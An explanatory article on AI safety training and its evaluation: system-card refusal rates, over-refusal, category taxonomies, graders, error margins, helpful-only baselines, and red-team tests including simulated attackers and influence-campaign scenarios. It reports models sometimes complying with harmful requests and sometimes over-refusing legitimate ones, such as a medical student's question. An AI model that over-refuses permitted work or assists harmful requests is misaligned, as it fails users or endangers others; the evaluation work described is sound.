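# How safety training reduces harmful outputs from AI models, and why gaps remain for illegal drugs

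## What safety training is and what its tests count as failure

Safety training is the part of a language model's training in which its developer teaches it to decline harmful requests or steer them toward something safe. A language model is a program that produces text in reply to text; OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude are built on such models. Developers test the training by sending the model harmful requests, sorted into categories such as fraud, violent extremism or illegal drugs, and counting how often it helps. They publish the counts in a system card, a document released with a new model that reports tests of its abilities and safety. Developers also revise these cards after release. OpenAI reworked the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) within six days of publishing it, so citations should include the version's date.

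### From text predictor to assistant

Training begins by running a very large body of text through the model and adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine its output, so that it gets better at predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one). For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI puts the amount at more than 10 trillion tokens, from web pages, reference works, technical documentation, source code and other text. The resulting model continues whatever text it is given. Given a question, it may answer or it may add more questions, because both patterns occur in its training text. It also learns much of the information in that text. OpenAI filters the material for safety, but a filter cannot easily separate harmful pharmacology from medical pharmacology, because most of the same knowledge serves both purposes.

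Post-training covers everything after that point, and it turns the predictor into an assistant. It usually has two stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer trains the model to imitate good answers to example requests. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, something scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

One way to produce the scores is to have people compare two answers and pick the better one. The developer then trains a second model to predict their choices and uses its predictions as the score. Anthropic hires crowd workers to make these comparisons, according to its *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (2026). An AI model can do the comparing instead, which saves human labor. The developer can also write down its principles and score answers against them, sometimes clause by clause. Anthropic calls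 its written principles a constitution and says post-training aims to produce an assistant whose behavior fits the values in it.

Safety training applies the same methods to harmful requests. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) is the fullest public account, in which OpenAI researchers describe the method behind GPT-5. They assign every training request to a category with a written policy that separates safe answers from unsafe ones. To make examples, they place the policy in front of the request, tell a model to consult it before answering, and record the model's reasoning and answer. A second model, which also has the policy, removes examples with unsafe answers. The researchers then train the model on the remaining examples, with the policy text removed from the requests, so that it learns to produce the policy-guided answer without seeing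 the policy. They then use reinforcement learning to train it further.

Current models may differ from this in ways outsiders can't see. Anthropic's cards contain only a few sentences on post-training, and the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found no meaningful change in that part of the newest card (Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*).

Whatever method the developer uses, safety training has to generalize beyond its examples, because no set of examples contains every harmful request. Guillaud (2026), in *De la difficulté à « faire dire non à l’IA »*, relays the journalist Arthur Holland Michel's description that a model will probably refuse a question that is statistically close to a forbidden one. Resemblance is a useful but fallible guide, so a model may refuse a harmless question that looks like a forbidden one or answer a harmful question that looks like homework.

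### Protections outside the trained model

Chatbot developers usually give the trained model a system prompt, a set of standing instructions it receives before the user's first message. Changing these instructions takes far less work than retraining the model. When Anthropic's reviewers found that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote overlong refusals, the company strengthened the wording in the system prompt of claude.ai, its consumer product, to ask for shorter ones.

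Other protections do not depend on the model following instructions. Classifiers check requests or answers and can block them. Probes read signals from inside the model while it runs. Staff and automated systems search past use for signs of abuse and can act against the accounts responsible. OpenAI describes its approach as layered, with trained refusals, classifiers, and detection and disruption of misuse after the fact. All the protections added around the model are called deployment safeguards.

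Because these safeguards are separate from the weights, a developer can sell the same model with two different sets of safeguards. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the two products share one underlying model. Fable has strong safeguards in biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, while organizations must apply for Mythos. A developer can also loosen a safeguard after launch. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the biology blocks on an earlier model, Claude Fable 5, by about 85% because they had caught too many harmless requests.

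Training and safeguards can overlap. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra to refuse a wider range of requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, so the restriction depends on both an account-level flag and behavior stored in the model's weights.

### Bare models, products and helpful-only versions

How often a model helps with harmful requests therefore depends on how people reach it. Outside companies use its API, the interface for developers, often without the maker's system prompt, while consumers use the finished product, so Anthropic reports results for both. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (September 2026) reports that the model gave harmless answers to 94.67% of harmful test requests on the API with no system prompt, and to 99.53% on claude.ai. The failure rate was 5.33% on the API and about eleven times lower, 0.47%, on claude.ai, even though the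 model's weights were the same.

Anthropic ran these tests without the classifiers and monitoring it applies in production, so neither figure fully reflects what users encounter. The bare-model figure better shows what training achieved, and it is the relevant one for a company that builds on the API and adds nothing of its own. The claude.ai figure is closer to what an ordinary user experiences.

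Comparisons between developers have the same problem. Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models, launched a safety ranking in December 2026 that covers both proprietary models and models whose weights anyone can download. According to the company's *Toward a safer future* (2026), it tests proprietary models through their makers' own services and runs the downloadable ones locally, without safety classifiers. The results fairly reflect what a motivated person could get from each model, but they are a poor way to compare training because some of the proprietary scores may include the effect of a filter.

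Developers also keep a helpful-only version of a model, which most people never see. It has had the training that makes it useful and little or none of the training that makes it refuse. Developers use it mainly to measure what the model can do. If a safety-trained model declines to help plan an attack, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have helped, which matters if someone later finds a way around the refusals. Anthropic used the helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 to test how well it could run an online influence campaign, and the company lets some outside evaluators work with versions that lack harmlessness training. Anthropic also uses helpful-only models in attack testing, where one plays a human attacker and tries to extract forbidden help from the protected model.

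Comparing a released model with its helpful-only version shows how much difference safety training made. Suppose the released model gives harmless answers to 97% of requests in some category. If the helpful-only version does so for 20%, training made a large difference. If it does so for 95%, training made little difference in that category, and the test requests were probably too easy.

Mythos 5.1 has the same weights as Fable 5.1, so it went through the same safety training, and the 94.67% above is its score. Anthropic's September card at one point describes it as having no safeguards, which can mislead readers into thinking it is a helpful-only model. It lacks only some of the protection around the weights.

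### Two opposite errors

Two people might ask a model about sleeping tablets. One has a prescription and wants to know whether it is safe to drink wine in the evening while taking them. The other wants help inventing symptoms so that a second doctor will prescribe more tablets, which they plan to sell. The two messages use mostly the same words, such as "tablets", "doses" and "doctor". If the model coaches the second person, the failure is called harmful compliance. Turning the first person away is over-refusal, and that patient may then mix alcohol with a sedative without having been warned of the danger.

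Developers use separate sets of requests to measure harmful answers and unnecessary refusals. For harmful requests, Anthropic reports the harmless response rate, the share of responses that a grader judged not to facilitate the harm. The grader is usually another model following a written rubric. For legitimate requests on sensitive subjects, Anthropic reports the over-refusal rate, the share that the model declined to engage with.

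A test that counts only one kind of error is easy to game. Artificial Analysis points out that a model that refused everything would rank first if only refusals counted. Likewise, a model that answered everything would rank first on a test of helpfulness alone. The Artificial Analysis index therefore combines refusals of harmful requests with answers to harmless ones, and gives the refusals more weight.

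Reducing harmful answers often means refusing more legitimate requests. On the API, Fable 5.1 refused none of the legitimate test requests. On claude.ai, where it failed far less often on harmful requests, it refused 0.34% of the legitimate ones. The failure rate on harmful requests and the refusal rate on legitimate ones apply to different groups of people, which are unlikely to be the same size. Suppose that of 10,000 requests on sensitive subjects, 100 are harmful. At the measured rates, the claude.ai system prompt would prevent about five harmful answers and cause about 34 needless refusals. Whether that is worth it depends on what the five answers would have enabled and what the 34 people needed.

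Better training can reduce both harmful answers and refusals of legitimate requests, so the trade-off between them is not fixed. In the same tests on claude.ai, Claude Sonnet 5 refused 1.54% of legitimate requests, a higher rate than Fable 5.1, and also did slightly worse on harmful ones.

### Safe answers that are not refusals

The harmless response rate counts all answers that do not facilitate the harm, not only refusals.

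In one of Anthropic's tests, a simulated user asked Claude Opus 4.8 to build a tool that would infer people's religion and ideology from their social media activity, and later presented the same tool as market research. The model declined and redirected the user by offering to help build audience groups from interests people had chosen to state. In another test, a simulated user wanted help with a social media campaign that relied on disguised accounts. Fable 5.1 answered only the harmless part of this mixed request. It helped with the legitimate messaging but declined to produce the posting schedule and fake account histories that would have made the accounts look independent.

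Partial answers matter most for dual-use requests, where the same answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose. Yuan and colleagues show how a model trained only to comply or refuse can fail on these requests. They sent o3, an OpenAI model trained this way, two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic charge. The first read like an engineering exercise, and the second sounded slightly more suspect. The model answered the first in full and refused the second. Since both requests sought the same information, at least one of the responses had to be wrong.

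Their remedy was to train on the safety of the answer and pay less attention to the apparent motive of the person asking. The model learns three kinds of response: a full answer when the request is harmless, a general answer without operational detail when the subject is restricted, and a refusal with an explanation and alternatives when no part of the request is safe to fulfil. An openly stated intention to do harm still calls for a refusal. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a safety score *s* and a helpfulness score *h*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

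*r* = *h* × *s*

To use invented numbers, a complete set of dangerous instructions might score 0.9 for helpfulness and 0 for safety, giving a reward of 0.9 × 0 = 0. A curt refusal might score 0.1 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. A refusal that suggests a lawful way to reach the same goal might score 0.6 for helpfulness and 1 for safety, giving 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. Training therefore pushes the model away from both dangerous answers and curt refusals.

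To isolate the effect, the researchers trained two models that differed only in the style of safety training. The one trained with the new reward was safer on dual-use requests and about as safe on the rest. Outside reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, rated 90% of its answers safe, against 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found it more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model more helpful in 30%. It gave somewhat more unsafe answers to openly malicious requests about illicit activity, though the researchers think these additional failures were probably mild. OpenAI was assessing its own method, but the controlled design makes this good evidence that a model can refuse less without becoming more dangerous overall.

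The approach makes grading harder. A flat refusal is easy to recognize, but two careful graders may disagree about an answer that declines the request in its opening line and then supplies half of what the user wanted. In its newest test of influence operations, Anthropic counts partial help toward a harmful result as harmful, even if the model doesn't finish the task. Artificial Analysis avoids some of this difficulty by using a refusal rate, because its index covers only harms that almost everyone condemns and that have no legitimate use. Many drug questions, by contrast, come from patients, nurses, worried parents, or people who will take the drug whatever the answer is.

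Safety-trained models now give harmless answers to the great majority of harmful test requests, but they fail noticeably more often in a few categories, including illegal drugs, where some recent models have done worst. An overall score can easily hide this difference. If a model gave harmless answers to 99% of requests in fifteen equally large categories and 70% in a sixteenth, its average would be just above 97%. Someone has to decide whether the difference reflects a real danger, a strict test or a defensible choice about whom to help, and whether to release the model anyway.

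## How to build and grade a test that reports results by category

An average can hide one weak category, so an evaluation needs enough requests in each category to score it separately. Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 4.8, released in May 2026, are a good example because Anthropic describes most of the steps. The company sends the model harmful and legitimate requests in 16 areas of its usage policy and in seven languages, has another model grade the answers, and reports each overall rate with an error margin. It also tests whole conversations. The choices made at each step can change a score as much as a new model does.

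### Choosing the categories

A tester begins with a list of harms. Developers usually take theirs from their own usage policies, while the builders of public benchmarks publish theirs for anyone to use. Some of these lists have no separate category for drugs, so tests built on them don't produce a drug score.

*Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023) describes a model that Meta trained to label requests and answers as safe or unsafe. One of the model's six categories, "Regulated or Controlled Substances", covers content that promotes the illegal production, transfer or consumption of regulated substances, including alcohol, tobacco and cannabis as well as illegal drugs. A tester who uses these categories gets a separate drug score, but it combines help with selling alcohol illegally and help with making heroin.

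AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry and academic consortium MLCommons, has twelve hazard categories but none for drugs. It groups drug crimes under "non-violent crimes" with offenses such as fraud and theft, so readers can't tell from the published score how a model did on drugs. Advice on taking a drug dangerously may also fall outside the definition, because the benchmark's examples of drug crime are about making, trafficking and smuggling. Anthropic's drug category, by contrast, covers high-risk dosing as well as synthesis.

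Zeng, Yang and colleagues (2024) built *AIR-Bench 2024* from government regulations and company policies, which they sorted into 314 narrow risk categories under three broader levels. Illegal and regulated substances form a separate group one level below "criminal activities". Readers can get a drug score from the detailed results but not from the broader scores alone, which is the same problem as with AILuminate.

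Anthropic had no category for drugs when it tested Claude Opus 4.6 on 15 topics in February 2026. It added one in April, when it tested Claude Mythos Preview, a model it released only to selected partners. Mythos Preview scored 1.4 points below Opus 4.6 overall, and Anthropic attributed almost all of the difference to the new category. In the same revision, Anthropic gave disordered eating its own category, after treating it as a small subset of suicide and self-harm, and merged two child-safety sets into one. Each of these changes can alter the overall average even if the model's behavior stays the same.

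It helps to write down a category's boundary before drafting its requests, and to label each request with a subtopic. For drugs, the labels might separate production, sale, acquisition and use. The tester can then regroup the results to match someone else's taxonomy, or check whether one subtopic accounts for most failures.

### Writing harmful and legitimate requests

Each category needs a set of harmful prompts and a set of legitimate ones. In February, Anthropic's standard test had 6,000 handwritten prompts. If that total covers both sets and is spread evenly across topics, each topic had about 200 harmful and 200 legitimate prompts. The harmful ones ranged from clear violations to requests whose danger depends on context.

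Legitimate requests take more care to write, because a request that no model would refuse can't measure over-refusal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 safe requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. They cover ten types, including words with two meanings, figurative language and questions about historical events. The test also has 200 unsafe requests as contrasts. Comparing the two sets shows whether a model responds to the meaning of a request or just to words like "kill". A drug category can use the same design, with questions from patients or pharmacology students that share vocabulary with the harmful set.

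Alarming words are only one cause of over-refusal. Anthropic also wrote legitimate requests with long justifications, such as one in which a medical student preparing a presentation asks which symptoms suggest that an emergency patient has been exposed to a chemical. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined, and its reply listed the detailed backstory among its reasons for suspicion. Opus 4.6 answered. Across all these requests, Sonnet 4.5 refused 8.50% and Opus 4.6 refused 0.04%. On the plainer standard set, Sonnet 4.5 refused less often than Opus 4.6, at 0.09% compared with 0.68%. Differences in languages and topics between the two sets may explain part of that reversal. Still, the over-refusal rate depends heavily on what kind of legitimate request the tester writes.

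Some requests belong in neither set. In a human trafficking test, a simulated user asked how contracts with "new, inexperienced models" should protect a modeling agency's investment. Claude Opus 4.6 treated this as a business question and gave contract advice that urged fairness. Claude Opus 4.5 objected to the framing and asked for more context. Anthropic's reviewers preferred Opus 4.5's response, though neither answer gave overtly harmful information. The company examined about 700 such ambiguous exchanges for Opus 4.6 and reported patterns in them without a score. That seems right, because a pass rate would falsely suggest that people agree on the correct answer.

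### Languages and model settings

Anthropic runs its standard requests in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. In the February results for Opus 4.6, the model gave harmless answers to 99.11% of harmful requests in English and 99.87% in Arabic, but it also refused 0.37% of legitimate requests in English and 1.09% in Arabic. An English-only test would have understated how often the model needlessly refuses requests in Arabic. A difference like this can also come from the translation, if a phrase sounds more threatening in one language than in another, so a fluent speaker should read the translated requests before anyone attributes the difference to the model.

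The model's settings also affect the result. Many Claude models can either answer at once or reason first, a mode Anthropic calls thinking. In April, Mythos Preview gave harmless answers to 98.33% of harmful requests without thinking and 97.35% with it. The headline figure, 97.84%, is the average of the two. Claude Fable 5.1 offers only the thinking mode, so in September Anthropic reported that mode alone. Comparing the September figure with an earlier average therefore mixes the effects of model and settings. Including a system prompt makes a larger difference than thinking does, as the claude.ai results showed.

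### Testing whole conversations

A single-turn test, with one request and one answer, doesn't measure how a model responds to users who rephrase a refused request or approach a harmful goal gradually. For multi-turn tests, Anthropic's policy experts write a specification for each case that describes the simulated user's persona, aims and tactics. A Claude model then writes that user's messages, and the model under test replies. A grader applies a rubric written for that area of risk. Anthropic reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout, so one serious lapse fails the whole conversation.

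The company tested Opus 4.6 on 98 such cases in ten risk areas. It ran each case ten times, varying details such as tone and situation, which produced nearly 1,000 conversations.

Anthropic warns against comparing multi-turn scores across risk areas, because the rubrics and the difficulty differ. Some of that caution should apply to single-turn results too. The drug requests in a test may be harder than the fraud requests, so a low drug score could reflect the requests rather than a weaker model. Comparing several models on the same drug requests avoids part of this problem. If one model does well and another does poorly, the difficulty of the requests can't fully explain the low score.

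Simulated users also start every conversation from scratch, while real users may return to one that has already gone wrong. For suicide and self-harm, Anthropic takes real conversations that users shared through its feedback button and has the new model continue them from partway through. The model treats the earlier replies as its own and tends to stay consistent with them, which makes the test harder. The test measures whether the model can change direction when the earlier replies were bad.

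### Grading the answers

The simplest way to grade is to search for refusal phrases. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) counted an answer as a refusal if such a phrase appeared in its first 400 characters. They chose the cutoff so that an answer that complied and then added a disclaimer would not count as a refusal. The rule is transparent and easy to repeat, but it counts a polite change of subject as compliance, and it counts an answer that refuses at first and then helps as a refusal. It is too crude for drug questions, which often call for a partial answer.

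Anthropic instead has a Claude model score the whole answer against a rubric. In May it replaced Claude Sonnet 4 with Opus 4.6 as the grader for its single-turn tests. The old grader tended to give scores at the extremes of the scale, and the new one gives more scores in the middle. Anthropic says the new grader catches moderate violations that the old one may have passed. For example, suppose the scale runs from 0 for harmless to 10 for seriously harmful, and anything above 3 counts as a failure. The old grader might give a 0 to an answer that reveals a few useful details, while the new one might give it a 5, so the same answer would now fail.

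A strict grader helps a developer find problems to fix. In September, Anthropic described its single-turn grading as deliberately conservative, to see a wider range of possible failures. Many of the flagged drug answers discouraged use but included procedural detail. A high failure rate under such a rubric shows that the model often breaks the developer's rules, but not how serious the violations are. Publishing the scores by severity, as well as the pass rate, would let readers judge that.

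When one Claude model grades another, the two may also share blind spots. If both wrongly classify a certain kind of detail as harmless, the test will miss it. Anthropic's policy experts read transcripts alongside the scores, which offers some protection. An outside tester can have specialists grade a random sample from each category without seeing the model's grades, then compare the two sets of grades. The tester needs to do this separately for each category, because the model may match the specialists on fraud but not on drugs.

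### How changes to the test moved the scores

Anthropic retested some models as its methods changed in the first half of 2026, so its cards show how much the same model's score can change. The figures below are harmless response rates for single requests and appropriate response rates for conversations about suicide and self-harm. The May figures come from the API without a system prompt.

| Model and test | February | April | May |
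|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Opus 4.6, single requests | 99.64% | 99.27% | – |
| Sonnet 4.6, single requests | – | 98.53% | 98.18% |
| Mythos Preview, single requests | – | 97.84% | 97.23% |
| Opus 4.6, self-harm conversations | 82% (±11) | 64% (±14) | – |
| Sonnet 4.6, self-harm conversations | – | 76% (±12) | 70% (±13) |
| Mythos Preview, self-harm conversations | – | 94% (±7) | 54% (±14) |

Mythos Preview's score on single requests fell by 0.61 points between April and May, slightly more than the 0.55 points by which Opus 4.8 beat its predecessor, Opus 4.7, in the May tests. The new grader probably explains some of the fall, because it was stricter about moderate violations. Anthropic's experts also refresh the requests from time to time, and the company attributes changes in older models' scores to routine updates in general. The published figures do not show how much each change contributed.

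The drop in the self-harm conversation score, from 94% to 54%, is far too large to be chance. In May, Anthropic switched from Claude Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.6 both to play the user and to grade the conversation. It found the new simulated user more sophisticated and persuasive, and the new grader slightly stricter. It also recalibrated a few rubrics. Any of these changes could have lowered the score.

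Sonnet 4.6 lost only 6 points, which is within its margin of error, whereas a uniformly stricter test would have lowered both models' scores by similar amounts. Mythos Preview led Sonnet 4.6 by 18 points in April and trailed it by 16 in May. Perhaps the new simulated user exposed a weakness particular to Mythos Preview, or the new grader marked down something in its style. Either way, someone choosing between the two models for a mental health service would have reached opposite conclusions in April and May.

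The February and April figures for Opus 4.6 came from an earlier revision. Anthropic's reviewers had noticed that Sonnet 4.6 sometimes delayed referring people to crisis services or validated their reluctance to seek help. To catch these failures better, the company split its single grader into one for suicide and one for self-harm, and Opus 4.6's score fell from 82% to 64%. The drop is only slightly larger than the combined error margins. It may well reflect failures the single grader had missed, in which case the lower score is more accurate.

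To find which change moved the score, a tester can make the changes one at a time. Running the new grader on the old, saved conversations isolates the effect of grading. Generating conversations with the new simulated user and giving them to the old grader isolates the effect of the simulated user. If the two effects don't add up to the whole change, they interact, or the rubrics account for the rest. Anthropic's cards don't include this breakdown, but they do include results for older models rerun under the new method, so comparisons within one card are much safer than comparisons between cards.

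### Error margins and sample size

The same test gives a slightly different result each time, because it uses a limited number of requests and the model's answers vary. An error margin estimates how much of a score could be due to chance. Testers usually report a 95% confidence interval. If they repeated the whole procedure many times, about 95% of the intervals they calculated would contain the true rate.

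Suppose a model gives harmless answers to 90% of the drug requests in a test. The table shows the confidence interval for three test sizes, calculated with the Wilson method, which works better than the simplest formula when samples are small or rates are near 100%. The last column is for a second model, or a later version of the same one, that scores 80% on a test of the same size.

| Requests | Harmless answers | 95% interval for the rate | Margin on the 10-point fall |
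|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 9 | 60% to 98% | ±31 points |
| 50 | 45 | 79% to 96% | ±14 points |
| 1,000 | 900 | 88% to 92% | ±3 points |

For two rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each measured on *n* separate requests, the approximate margin on the difference is

1.96 × √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n* + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*]

With 50 requests, this gives 1.96 × √(0.09/50 + 0.16/50), or about 0.14. A measured fall of 10 points could therefore reflect a true change anywhere from a fall of 24 points to a rise of 4. With 1,000 requests, the fall is clearly real. The formula is only rough for 10 requests, where changing one answer moves the score by 10 points.

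Xu and colleagues ran into this problem when they studied whether training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, further on its own answers makes it refuse fewer harmful requests. On a test of 10 prompts, the refusal rate fell by 10 points, which agreed with earlier reports that such training erodes safety. But the rate had not fallen steadily during training, the way a real decline might. They then wrote 50 prompts in nine categories, including regulated goods, and sampled four answers to each. Three runs of this larger test on the same saved versions of the model showed falls of only 5, 1 and 0.5 points.

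The larger test could still give misleading results. For a second training method, three runs showed falls of 1.5, 11.5 and 0.5 points, and the 11.5-point fall was statistically significant. If the researchers had run the test only once, they might have published that result. They concluded only that any change was smaller than about 11 points, so the method may have had no effect or one large enough to matter.

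Two hundred answers to 50 prompts are not 200 independent pieces of evidence, because a model that refuses a prompt once will probably refuse it again. Allowing for this clustering, Xu and colleagues found that the variance was 1.8 to 2.8 times what a simple calculation assumes, so their 200 answers gave about as much information as 70 to 110 independent ones. Answers to one request translated into seven languages may be correlated in the same way. Collecting more answers to each prompt gives a better estimate of how the model handles those particular prompts, but measuring how it handles the category requires more prompts.

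For this reason, Anthropic's margins may be too narrow. Opus 4.8's overall rate of 97.98% has a margin of ±0.11 points. If these are 95% intervals, a margin that small would require about 60,000 independent answers. The standard set had 6,000 handwritten prompts in February, so the calculation probably counts translations and repeated runs as independent. If so, the margin reflects uncertainty about results on these prompts better than uncertainty about results on all the requests users might send. Anthropic doesn't explain why Fable 5.1's API score in September had a much wider margin of ±0.73 points, equivalent to about 3,600 independent answers.

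Dividing a test into categories makes the margin of error wider for each category than for the whole test. A thousand requests spread over 16 categories leave about 62 in each, so a category score is about as precise as the 50-request row above. More categories also make a false alarm more likely. If a tester compares two equally safe models in 16 independent categories, each at the usual 95% level, there is about a 56% chance that at least one category will show a "significant" difference. A surprising result in one category is therefore a reason to test that category again with new requests.

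Repeating the test on an unchanged model is another useful check. Xu and colleagues gave the same model 200 mathematics problems twice, at a setting meant to produce the same answer each time. The verdict still changed on 7.5% of them, mostly because of how the computers group requests for processing. A developer that sees the score move two points after retraining should know how much it moves without retraining.

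### When models outgrow a test

A test is saturated when nearly every model passes nearly every item. It can still reveal a sudden failure, but it no longer separates good models from better ones. A perfect score also doesn't show that a model never fails. Opus 4.8 gave harmless answers to all 300 harmful requests in Anthropic's election test, but a model that fails 1% of the time would have about a one in twenty chance of doing the same.

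By February, Anthropic considered its standard requests nearly saturated and tried a harder set. It used a model to generate 140,000 requests, with 5,000 harmful and 5,000 legitimate ones in each of 14 policy areas. Anthropic then made the intent of the harmful requests less explicit and added elaborate justifications to the legitimate ones. In one trafficking example, the rewritten request asked for much the same help without stating the criminal purpose outright.

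The new set was hardly more difficult for the newest models. Opus 4.6 gave harmless answers to 99.18% of the harmful requests and Opus 4.5 to 99.28%. The set had so many requests that even this 0.1-point difference was statistically significant, although Anthropic's reviewers found no meaningful difference in safety between the two models. In April, Mythos Preview scored 99.14% on the set meant to be harder and 97.84% on the standard one. The harder set had no drug requests, so it left out the model's weakest category. Rewording requests in areas a model already handled well added less difficulty than adding a new area did.

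Anthropic dropped the set in May. Recent models scored at or near the ceiling on both its harmful and its legitimate requests, and the company learned little from it that it couldn't learn from the smaller, handwritten sets. The company's experts now revise those handwritten requests to follow new threats and patterns of real use. Revision keeps the test informative but makes this year's score harder to compare with last year's. A tester can make comparison easier by keeping a portion of the requests private and unchanged, reporting its results separately, and running older models on the revised portion as well.

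## How to measure what safety training changed

A model can pass a safety test for reasons unrelated to its safety training. It may know too little to help, or the requests may be too easy. *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) found that a model with no added safety examples still gave safe answers when asked for its opinions.

A tester can rule out these explanations by giving the same requests, under the same settings and with the same grader, to versions of the model with and without safety training. If *f*₀ is the failure rate without safety training and *f*₁ the rate with it, there are two ways to express the change:

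absolute reduction = *f*₀ − *f*₁

relative reduction = (*f*₀ − *f*₁) / *f*₀

The gap between two categories after safety training depends on both the model's failure rates before training and how much training reduced them, and the finished scores alone can't separate these two factors. Suppose training cuts the failure rate from 80% to 10% on drug requests and from 30% to 2% on fraud requests. The reduction is 70 percentage points for drugs and only 28 for fraud, although in relative terms it is slightly smaller for drugs (88% against 93%). Someone who saw only that the finished model was 8 points worse on drugs might mistakenly think the developer had neglected that category.

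A helpful-only model is a better baseline than a pure text predictor, which may fail to answer a harmful request only because it doesn't yet act as an assistant. Outside researchers rarely have a helpful-only model, so they either add safety training to a released model or remove its safeguards. The first method measures only the effect of the added training, and the released model may already have had a lot of safety training or very little. Messenger (2026), in *Detecting Safety Training Modification in Language Models via Activation Analysis*, sent 20 harmful requests to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3, an ordinary released assistant model, which complied with 95% of them.

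Most comparisons in system cards are between one model and the next, which doesn't isolate the effect of safety training. For example, Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos Preview refused 93.75% of harmful computer-use tasks and Opus 4.6 refused 87.05%. Even if that difference were larger than the margin of error, the two models differ in much more than their safety training. The safe-completion experiment by Yuan and colleagues compared two styles of safety training but didn't include a model without safety training.

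### Early comparisons

Anthropic's *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022) was an early comparison of how four types of model, each at three sizes, responded to red teaming, or deliberate attempts to make a model produce harmful output. The first type was a plain text predictor, and the second was the same kind of model with a prompt asking it to be helpful, honest and harmless. The third generated several answers and used a scoring model to choose among them. The fourth was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

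The models trained with reinforcement learning became harder to attack as they got larger, while the other three types showed no such trend. This was good evidence that training could add resistance that size and prompting alone did not. But the training rewarded helpfulness and harmlessness together, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rewarding harmlessness.

*Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* came closer by varying the number of safety examples and comparing the resulting models. In one comparison, people judged answers from three models trained with 0, 500 and 2,000 added safety examples. Models trained on more safety examples complied less often with a set of physically dangerous instructions. Models trained on too many began to refuse harmless requests that sounded unsafe. A steady change as the amount of safety training increases is stronger evidence that the training caused it than a single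 before-and-after comparison, because an accident in one training run is unlikely to produce that pattern.

*Tulu 3* (2024) reports an experiment on an openly documented family of models. The developers removed the safety examples from the supervised fine-tuning data and trained the model again on everything else. The average safety score changed, while most other skills stayed about the same. This is a clean with-and-without comparison, at least for supervised fine-tuning and overall safety.

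### A comparison with a helpful-only model

Anthropic published a more recent comparison in April 2026, from its tests of Mythos Preview. The company tested whether the model could run an online influence campaign by itself, using simulated social media tools in an artificial environment where moderators and opponents of the campaign interfered. In one scenario, a user asked for a campaign of fake grassroots activity to discourage a candidate's supporters from voting. In the other, the user wanted emotionally charged messages to inflame divisions between demographic groups. Each scenario had 70 success criteria, and the score was the average share that the model met.

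| Helpful-only version | Voter suppression | Polarization |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 41.8% | 34.0% |
| Opus 4.6 | 54.4% | 33.7% |
| Mythos Preview | 59.5% | 42.1% |

When Anthropic ran the same scenarios on the fully trained versions, the completion rate was near 0% because the models generally refused at the start. The models and tasks were the same, so harmlessness training is a reasonable explanation for the difference. The fully trained versions' scores alone would not have shown that the newest model was the most capable of the three at this task.

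The percentages measure how much of a campaign the model completed, not failure rates. A helpful-only model that agreed to every step but failed at 60% of them would score 40%. Anthropic concluded that even Mythos Preview needed substantial human direction for most steps. A harmless response rate wouldn't show this, because it counts clumsy attempts to help the same as competent ones.

The large drop was also measured on only two tasks, both of which Anthropic describes as straightforward violations of its usage policy. Such requests are the easiest kind to refuse. Many drug requests are more ambiguous, and the same training could have a much smaller effect on them. Anthropic gives no exact figure for the trained models and no error margins.

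### Adding safety training to agents

Safety training that works in conversation may not carry over to agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) note in *AgentAlign* that two commercial models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash, refused nearly 90% or more of the harmful questions in a text benchmark but fewer than 20% of the tasks in AgentHarm, a benchmark of harmful agent tasks.

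The researchers then trained three small open models on harmful agent requests paired with refusals, along with legitimate tasks paired with successful runs. They tested each model on AgentHarm's 176 harmful tasks and 176 legitimate counterparts, before and after training. Ministral-8B's average score fell from 67.4% to 10.5% on harmful tasks and from 69.1% to 63.3% on legitimate ones. Qwen-2.5-7B's score fell from 41.9% to 6.7% on harmful tasks and rose from 53.4% to 64.2% on legitimate ones. The third model, Functionary, also improved on both, but its refusal rate on legitimate tasks rose from 0.6% to 12.5%.

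The training data contained thousands of examples of successful tool use as well as refusals, so the models' better scores on legitimate tasks don't show that learning to refuse made them more capable. To measure the effect of each part of the data, Zhang and colleagues retrained the Qwen model with one part missing at a time. Without the harmful requests, its harmful score returned almost to its level before this training. Without the legitimate tasks the researchers had written, its score on legitimate tasks dropped to about 35%. The first test is close to the ideal comparison, because the two trained models differed mainly in whether they had seen harmful requests and refusals.

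*On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment* (Yin, Li and Wang, 2026) reports results by category. Its method, FATE, trains an agent on corrected versions of its own mistakes. The agent attempts a set of tasks, and automatic checks score each attempt for security, usefulness, unnecessary refusal and valid use of tools. For each failure, the same agent proposes eight corrected attempts, which go through the same checks. The method discards candidates that fall short of the minimum standard for usefulness, refusal or tool use. It also discards a candidate if another scores at least as well on every measure and better on at least one. The agent then trains on a selection of the remaining candidates, and the whole cycle runs twice.

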